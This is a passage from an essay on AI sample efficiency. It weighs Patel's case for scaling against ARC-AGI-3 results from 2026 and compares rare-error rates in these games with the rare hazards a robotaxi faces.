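Some developers think that pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will be enough, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. Patel sets out much of this case himself. An office job is mostly common tasks, and a company can collect enough examples of those to train a model. No person lives long enough to read every public program before writing one, but a model can read them once and then use what it learned in billions of sessions.

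The cost of training data for a rare skill is spread over far fewer uses, so poor sample efficiency matters most in the tail. Patel accepts that some jobs involve unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Longer reasoning can make up for some missing training examples. A model that has never seen a question may still work out the answer from what it knows, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it spelled out a word to count its letters. A model cannot work out an obscure person's birthday by reasoning, but it can sometimes find the date through retrieval.

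AI companies also hope to build automated AI researchers that will solve the problem of sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently could do this.

### Unfamiliar games

The strongest recent evidence for the current approach comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a system into small, game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments.

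When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% about six weeks later, in September. These gains show that the March score did not prove such models unable to cope with novelty.

The September figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and controls what stays in its working memory. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models. The 37-point difference suggests that much of the model's remaining weakness was in keeping track of what it had already tried.

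These results weaken the claim that a new learning method is necessary for unfamiliar tasks. They don't show that models now learn from as few examples as people do, because the scores don't measure how much data was used in training. Developers may also have trained models on many similar games after the benchmark came out, which would make its games less new to a model than to a person. The scores alone also cannot show which training changes produced the improvement.

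They also barely measure the rate of rare errors. Even if a system solved 100 independent environments without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, by the same formula Kalra and Paddock applied to cars. A robotaxi with a 3% chance of mishandling each construction zone would be unusable.

The games also differ from most tail inputs in that a system can start exploring right away, since every environment in ARC-AGI-3 is unfamiliar and a wrong move does little harm. On the road, a closed lane may come after thousands of miles of ordinary freeway, and the car has to detect that something is different before it has any reason to explore. By then it may have no safe way to experiment.
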